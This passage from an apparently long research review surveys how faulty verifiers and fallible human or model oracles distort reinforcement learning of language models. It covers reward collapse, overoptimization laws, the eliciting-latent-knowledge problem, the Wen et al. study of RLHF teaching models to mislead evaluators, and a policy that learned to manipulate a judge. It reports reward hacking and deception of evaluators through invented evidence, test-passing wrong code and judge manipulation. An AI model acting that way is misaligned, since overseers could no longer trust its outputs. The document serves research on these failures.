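In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier. The policy adopted a style of answering in which the word is common, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers, and one of those styles led to invented results.

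Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers that have the feature, and $A^*(y)$ is how far an answer's true reward is above or below its group's average, in standard deviations. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the feature are right more often than others. When the experiment was repeated with many short phrases, the outcome depended mainly on $C(t)$ and on how common the phrase was at the start.

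| Feature at the start | Right more often than average | Right less often than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Can spread along with right answers and cause a plateau | Usually fades, with little effect |

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would go. When the verifier accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer, instead of both, it made fewer false positives at the start. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

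They also tested whether occasional use of the perfect verifier could prevent the damage.

| Outcome with the faulty verifier | Perfect verifier needed | Verdicts from it in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not needed to reach a similar final accuracy | 0 |
| Plateau | One step in 10 turned most of the plateau into a delay | 12,800 |
| Collapse | One step in 10 only slowed it; one step in 2 prevented it | 64,000 |

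The last column follows from the 256 answers in each step. A program can easily supply that many verdicts, but a panel of experts could not. In most cases the policy also kept the feature and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the policy learned nothing from it, and nearly all the useful training came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

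These were artificial errors in a simple task, but policies have exploited ordinary scorers too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs with a model judge collapsed on mathematics problems. In another experiment, training a small policy on a step-by-step scorer's ratings reduced the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Moya and colleagues explain how reward can rise while correctness falls. They assume the verifier accepts every right answer. If it accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong, then the policy is right $p(1-q)$ of the time. If $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while $q$ rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the policy appears to improve, but the share of right answers falls from 0.42 to 0.385.

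Two effects can make $q$ grow. An update that favors right answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more, if accepted errors share features with right answers. Accepted errors also contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so their influence grows as they become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when accepted errors started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

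Moya and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a small language model and a verifier that checked only part of each answer. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were right, 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40% were rejected. If the model reproduced these proportions, the verifier accepted 43% of its wrong answers at the start, so $J$ was about 0.57. The equation for random errors predicts that such a model will improve. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right, so $J$ was below 0.01.

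In the same task, a trusted source checked accepted answers during training, and its verdicts were used to make the wrong ones less probable. Checking every accepted answer gave 97.2% correctness, and checking a random quarter gave 95.2%. These results are far more encouraging than the result with alternating verifiers, but the correction needs to cover the errors the policy makes. The artificial task had one obvious kind of error, so a random quarter of the answers included many examples of it.

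### Corrupted rewards and overoptimization

Researchers studied these problems before developers applied reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered an agent whose observed reward can differ from its true reward because of a faulty sensor or a software bug. Such an agent may seek out situations where the fault gives it the maximum observed reward, even if the true reward is small. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning does badly here, even when the agent tries to allow for corruption. When the sensor errors are systematic, richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely. Under some assumptions, making the agent choose partly at random reduces the problem, because the agent then pursues the highest observed reward less forcefully.

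In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize a language model against a learned reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced the human oracle with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were correct by definition. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

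If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, the gold score $R$ followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at $d=2$, or about 150 answers to choose from, and returns to its starting value at $d=4$. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall as their verifier chose among more solutions. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

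Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak score and delayed the fall that followed, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Larger policies did not overoptimize faster. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early, though this result might depend on the experiment's settings.

Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer that the reward model scores at 4 then has an expected gold score of 2. Choosing answers with higher reward model scores raises the expected gold score by only half as much, but never lowers it. The observed fall in gold score therefore shows that the reward models' errors were not noise of this kind.

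*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect. The exact constants from 2022 have little relevance to current models because they come from experiments on GPT-3 series policies.

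### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some scoring errors do no harm and others speed up learning. In the simplest case they analyze, training changes the strength of an answer $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An error on a very improbable answer therefore has almost no effect. Giving a bad answer the wrong score is also usually harmless if the score is still below the average, because training will continue to make that answer less likely.

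Helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The formula gives $0.01\times1.44=0.014$ for the excellent answer and $0.3\times1.24=0.372$ for the mediocre one, so training strengthens the mediocre answer 26 times as fast. The policy may become almost certain to give the mediocre answer and take a very long time to switch to the excellent one. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average is −0.98 and only the excellent answer gains strength. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

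The proof assumes a model much simpler than a language model, trained on a single question using exact calculations instead of samples. The researchers also tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it to do so. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, which fits the gains from checklist rewards in *Soft-SVeRL*.

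Ranking accuracy, the usual test of reward models, counts all ranking errors as equally bad. Shang and colleagues tried a version that ignores a ranking error if every inferior answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the oracle. The new measure was usually better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve the policy most, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

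## What a model learns when the oracle itself is wrong

Even if a scorer reproduces every one of its oracle's verdicts, a model trained on those verdicts can learn to give wrong answers, because the oracle makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that reviews code. An engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and developers train the model to predict the right label. Suppose the training programs are simple enough that the engineer labels all of them correctly. Two policies then fit the labels equally well: "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". They give different answers only when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

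| Program | Engineer's label | "Is the code correct?" | "What would the engineer say?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no bug | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Simple, obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Complex, subtle bug | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The two policies would stay tied on simple programs, however many were labeled. Adding complex programs to the test set would make the wrong policy look better, just as a scorer that copied the oracle's mistakes looked better than one that was always right. The code reviewer is a learned scorer, so the problem affects scorers as well as the models trained on them.

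### The 2021 report

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. The video would also look good if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

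The developers therefore add a reporter, which has access to these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenarios where people can be sure of the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

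They point out that any mistake in the human labels favors the human simulator, which copies the mistake. If the labels are all correct, the two reporters have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Friedl and colleagues turn these two observations into theorems. They call the human simulator an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

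### Truthfulness, honesty and simulation

Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $D$ the model's answer, $E$ the answer the evaluator judges to be true, and $o$ everything the model observes, including the question.

| Term | The model's answer $D$ | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $Y$ | The facts |
| Honest | The $y$ with the highest $\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o)$ | The model's own beliefs, $\Pr_A$ |
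| Evaluation simulator | The $y$ with the highest $\Pr(E=y \mid o)$ | The evaluator's likely verdict |

An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too, but he had the information he needed to get the call right.

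Honesty and truthfulness coincide for a model that observes enough to determine the answer and has accurate beliefs about the world. The proof relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that a model that performs almost optimally under every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the reward the model loses relative to the best possible policy. If the observations determine the answer, the model gives the true answer a probability of at least $1 - C\delta$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. When $C\delta$ is below one half, the true answer is the model's best guess, so an honest answer is also truthful.

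If a model's beliefs were accurate, rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. In practice, developers can only reward answers that the evaluator thinks are true.

### If the evaluator makes mistakes in training

The first theorem has three main premises:

1. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes on some of the training questions.
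3. The model is robustly capable, which means that it earns the highest possible average reward on every kind of question used in training.

The model is therefore an evaluation simulator, provided that some technical conditions also hold, chiefly that its answer affects nothing except its reward.

A model can learn an evaluator's mistake if, given what the model observes, the most probable truth differs from the evaluator's most probable verdict. Suppose the model recognizes a bug that the engineer overlooks 80% of the time. Answering "correct" then gets an average reward of 0.8, and answering "incorrect" gets 0.2. A robustly capable model answers "correct", even though it accurately believes the code is incorrect. If the engineer overlooked only 10% of such bugs, at random, the honest answer, "incorrect", would get the higher average reward, 0.9. This agrees with the earlier result that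 random errors slow learning without reversing it.

When a model is unsure whether a program has a bug, it can learn an evaluator's mistakes even if the evaluator catches most bugs. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of containing a bug, given everything the model observes, and the evaluator catches 70% of bugs and never rejects bug-free code. The evaluator will label the program "incorrect" with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and "correct" with probability 0.58. The model therefore earns more reward on average for answering "correct", even though the honest answer is "incorrect".

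The proof establishes how the model answers the kinds of questions used in training, but not how it will answer other kinds. A model could match the engineer on every kind of program in the training set and still output its own judgment, rather than the engineer's, on a new kind.

### If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator is right about every training question but wrong about some questions outside the training set, and that the training method does not favor one robustly capable model over another. Friedl and colleagues conclude that the method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

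The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that is most probably true with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to exactly the same answers on the training questions, so an indifferent method has no basis for rejecting a model that matches the evaluator perfectly. Outside the training set, that model gives the evaluator's wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend.

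This conclusion is much weaker than the first. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. The same premises also allow training to produce an honest model.

### What happens if a premise fails

The first theorem depends heavily on the model being perfectly capable, and no real model is. If 1% of the training labels contain learnable mistakes, an honest model can match 99% of the labels and a simulator 100%. A robustly capable model has to match the last 1% too, but a real training run may end before the model has learned to predict the engineer's oversights. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model because it isn't good enough at its task, so this exception becomes less likely as models improve. Limited capability doesn't help in the same way if the labels are perfect, because a simulator and an honest model of equal skill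 would still match them equally well.

Indifference matters only for the second theorem. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods surely favor some solutions over others, but this helps developers only if they have reason to think theirs favors honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu initially found it plausible that training would favor honesty, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and translating this into words may be the most natural way to answer. They considered several ways to strengthen the preference for translation and found a possible counterexample to each. A preference among models that earn equal reward can't prevent the outcome in the first theorem, because there the simulator earns a higher reward.

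Both theorems also assume that the reward depends only on the model's answers and on facts the developers can observe. If developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward it for reporting those beliefs, and neither proof would apply. But this method would have to be reliable on questions that people can't answer, and its reliability there is hard to check for the same reason that those questions are hard to label.

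An evaluator who is right about every question the model could face would also remove the problem. Better instruments can bring an evaluator closer to this. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its position by one degree. But the second theorem applies as long as the evaluator is wrong about some kind of question, however rare.

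The problem becomes harder without the last premise, that the model and the developers share the same concepts. In an example from the 2021 report, a person thinks of the diamond as being "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translation is simple here because the reporter can look up the diamond's location and choose the matching description. If a model's concepts had no counterpart in human ones, it would be unclear what an honest answer is. Friedl and colleagues leave this difficulty to future work, but ARC described mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty of the problem. A solution that works under all of Friedl and colleagues' assumptions could therefore still fail on the part ARC considered hardest.

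### An experiment with human evaluators

To observe an evaluation simulator directly, researchers would have to show that a model believes one answer but gives another because the evaluator would approve it. The experiments below tested whether training on a fallible source of approval produces wrong answers that the source accepts. This is easier to observe, but the experiments didn't measure the models' beliefs.

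Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks for which they already had trustworthy answers. In the first, from the dataset QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people had determined the right answer without a time limit. In the second, from the dataset APPS, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests (34 on average).

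Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and once with a general reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model if its code passed the two simplest official tests. They had noticed that their human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

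The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged output from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced it. In this report's terms, these evaluators are the oracle and the original answer keys give true correctness.

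| | Answers, task-specific reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the rise in approval came mainly from wrong output that looked right. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Guessing at random between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators were a weak oracle from the start, and they did worse than guessing after the model was trained with the task-specific reward model.

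The evaluators were no less careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes per answer both before and after training, and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

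Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This comparison is good evidence that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect.

They then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. This kind of probe had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with the flawed reward, it did little better than chance. The model may have represented the errors in a way that the probe missed, or it may not have represented them at all. In the second case, it misled people without being dishonest in the sense defined above.

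### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found faults that could account for much of the result. They object to Wen and colleagues' claim that the effect arose from a standard training process, but they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

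The most serious faults concern the reading questions. The reward models never saw the passage, as the list of inputs in Wen and colleagues' appendix confirms, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged the shortened version insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Without the missing text, a policy can learn to argue better but not to be right more often. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

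They then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also revised the reward model's prompt.

| Setup | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% |
| Full passages, newer model, new prompts | 49% | 72% |

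In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the improvement, while changing the model or prompts seems to have been enough to stop the decline.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they don't know whether people would have found the new model's remaining mistakes more convincing. They had enough computing power for only a few runs and didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though it lacked the same information. They examined the programming task only briefly. For that task, the code cut short about one in three problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But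 most descriptions were complete and the reward came from real tests, so these faults weaken that result less.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text and the reward model was meant to reproduce this weakness. The first author added that human judges in earlier research on debate hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. Wen and colleagues also argued that cutting off long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that they never trained the model on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

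The reply reasonably defends studying a badly informed oracle, since a passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,800 words and few people can read that in three minutes. But the reply doesn't explain why the policy also had to work without most of the passage. Even if real evaluators are short of time, a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the text. The human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The repaired run suggests that a policy able to find the right answer may improve its reward by doing so.

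### A misled gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large language model, the "gold" judge, as the oracle. Following the design of Gao and colleagues' experiments, they trained smaller judges to predict its ratings. The tasks were general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. Some smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do by copying the gold judge's written reasoning.

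Policies trained with the immediate judges followed the familiar pattern, in which the gold judge's scores eventually fell while the smaller judge's kept rising. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. This was a success by the usual standard, since the experiment was meant to optimize the gold judge's scores.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that one of the highest-scoring policies, a small Llama model, had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that manipulated the judge into giving a high score. The gold judge kept giving this text high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. The oracle itself was therefore making the mistakes, and the policy had learned to exploit them without training directly on the gold judge's scores, because it trained on a smaller judge with the same weaknesses.

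A judge's agreement with the oracle on ordinary responses didn't predict this outcome. On a fixed set of such responses, the largest immediate judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that trained the manipulative policy scored 85.9, but its ratings were evidently closer to the gold judge's on the unusual text that the policy learned to produce.

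Using a different judge, GPT-4.1, didn't expose the problem either. It preferred the manipulative policy to the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. That score put a model with 8 billion parameters ahead of several much stronger ones. Policies that started from two other small models scored lower, so the result depends partly on the starting model. The researchers discovered the manipulation by reading the responses themselves, and found it in all of the roughly 100 they inspected.

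## Methods that allow for an oracle that can be wrong

Several methods drop part of the assumption that the oracle is right and instead rely on things such as a few correct labels or a second model that looks for mistakes.

| Method | What the oracle may get wrong | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting noisy labels | Many of the labels | A small set of correct labels |
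| Asking several judges | Any one judge's verdict | That the judges don't share their mistakes |
| Modeling the evaluator's beliefs | What an answer contains or does | An account of what the evaluator believed and of what was true |
| Training for checkable answers | Answers that are hard to follow | An answer key during training |
| Debate | Work too long to check in full | An able opponent, and the oracle's verdict on a single step |
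| Spot checks on one model | A small fraction of the verdicts | That no small group of verdicts decides the outcome |

### A few clean labels among many noisy ones

A developer may have many cheap labels, some of them wrong, and enough money for experts to recheck a few. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rechecked labels to estimate how unreliable the others are. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the oracle rejects an answer if it is right, and $\nu$ the probability that the oracle accepts it if it is wrong. Both can vary from answer to answer. For example, annotators rarely misjudge a reply that moves a meeting to 2 p.m. when the user asked for 10 a.m., but they often disagree about whether practical advice or sympathy is the better response to someone in distress.

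Suppose a scorer trains on a right answer. If its loss is $\ell_1$ when the label is "right" and $\ell_0$ when the label is "wrong", its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \ell_1 + \mu\,(\ell_0-\ell_1)$$

The first term is the loss with a correct label, and the second is the distortion from wrong labels. If the scorer rates the answer 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.2, the expected loss is $0.105 + 0.2\times2.198 = 0.545$, and lowering the rating to 0.8 reduces this loss. For a wrong answer, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ swap and $\nu$ replaces $\mu$.

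The distortion does the most harm when error rates differ between kinds of answers. Suppose annotators accept 60% of wrong answers that are well written but only 50% of right answers that are clumsy. A scorer trained on their labels will learn to give the well-written wrong answers 0.6 and the clumsy right ones 0.5, so it will rank the wrong answers higher.

Pan and colleagues replace the two losses with corrected ones:

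$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}\qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The denominator is the oracle's Youden's J on that answer, so this is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to training. With $\mu=0.2$, $\nu=0.1$ and a rating of 0.9, the corrected loss is −0.522 if the label is "right" and 2.616 if it is "wrong". A right answer gets the label "right" 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.105, the same as the uncorrected loss with a correct label. The two are always equal if the developer knows the exact error rates and $\mu+\nu$ is below 1.

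Even a rather poor oracle can meet that condition. The engineer in the earlier example overlooked 80% of bugs of a certain kind, so training on her raw labels favored approving the buggy code. If she never rejects good code, J is 0.2 and the correction still gives the right average loss, although dividing by 0.2 makes the estimate very noisy. If she overlooks the bug every time, J is zero and no correction is possible.

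In practice, a small network has to estimate $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each answer, and these values are used to convert each noisy label into an estimate of true correctness. Training then compares the noisily labeled answers and their estimated correctness with the clean set by optimal transport, which matches the items in two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The difference is larger if the answers differ in meaning or the labels differ, so the network learns error rates that make the correctness estimates agree with the clean labels on similar answers.

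Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated answers. They set aside 5% of the training labels as clean and reversed some of the others, at rates that varied between answers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that each scorer explains. A negative value means the scorer did worse than one that always predicts the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
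|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best of 20 rival methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates vary helped on all three datasets, but CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was modest. Policies trained on the corrected reward model also behaved more safely. On HarmBench, a safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 after training with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

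These experiments used artificial noise and counted a dataset's original labels as "clean". In UltraFeedback, a model supplied the original ratings. The results therefore show that the method can recover a dataset's labels after someone has corrupted them, which is easier than finding out which answers are right. If the experts who recheck the labels have the same blind spot as the annotators, the network will learn that the annotators make no mistakes there.

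### Several judges

Majority voting needs no clean labels. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3\times0.8^2\times0.2 = 0.896$$

The majority vote of nine such judges would be right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, adding voters brings the majority's accuracy ever closer to 100%.

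If nine judges are each right 80% of the time but all make the same mistake on a tenth of the questions, the majority is wrong on that tenth. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 90%, however many similar judges the developer adds.

Shared mistakes are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven developers. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The oracle was the majority vote of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the models were right 68% of the time on average. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached only 72.0%.

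A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

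Kohli repeated the test on two other inference tasks and on pairs of responses from RewardBench.

| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. But panels were unreliable even when they were unanimous. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would almost never make the same mistake.

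Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement between judges, without clean labels. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority. A judge that shares the others' mistakes agrees with them more often, so the method can overrate it. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, gave 72.2%.

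Many of the items were ambiguous, and on some of them the models may have been right and the crowd wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The experiment also used models that are no longer the newest, and it counted only their votes. Tian and colleagues had raised accuracy on JudgeBench by nine points when they gave one model the other judges' explanations as well as their votes.

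Human panels may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but draws their labels at random from the crowd's answers to each item, so the estimate leaves out any bias one person has across many items.

The same difficulty arises when people use many AI agents to do research. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, shared weights, data and training may make the agents' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. Ten experiments that support a conclusion are much weaker evidence if they all have the same flaw. The paper argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

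### What the evaluator believed

People can give bad feedback because they misunderstand what they saw. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. Ordinary training treats this as approval of what the hand did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating it as approval of what the evaluators thought the hand did. A developer who knows the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball can reward actual grasping.

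The theory describes each answer by its features. Let $\lambda$ be the features that the answer has, $\beta$ the features that the evaluator believes it has, and $R$ the value she places on each feature. Then

$$\text{feedback} = \beta\cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \lambda\cdot R$$

The developer uses the feedback to work out $R$, then applies $R$ to the true features. For example, suppose an evaluator gives valid code 2 points and takes off 5 for a security flaw, but the developer doesn't know these numbers. The evaluator rates two valid programs with the same flaw and notices it only in the first.

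| Program | True features | What she believes | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Valid, flawed | Valid, flawed | −3 | −3 |
| Second | Valid, flawed | Valid | 2 | −3 |

The second rating shows that valid code is worth 2 points, so the first shows that a flaw is worth $-3-2=-5$. The developer can correct the second rating from 2 to −3. A policy trained on the raw feedback would instead learn that flaws are fine if the evaluator doesn't see them.

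If she had noticed no flaws, her feedback would be equally consistent with disliking flaws and with wanting them. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback is sufficient if the true features of every possible answer are a weighted sum of the features she believes the rated answers have. In the example, she has to notice the flaw at least once, but not every time.

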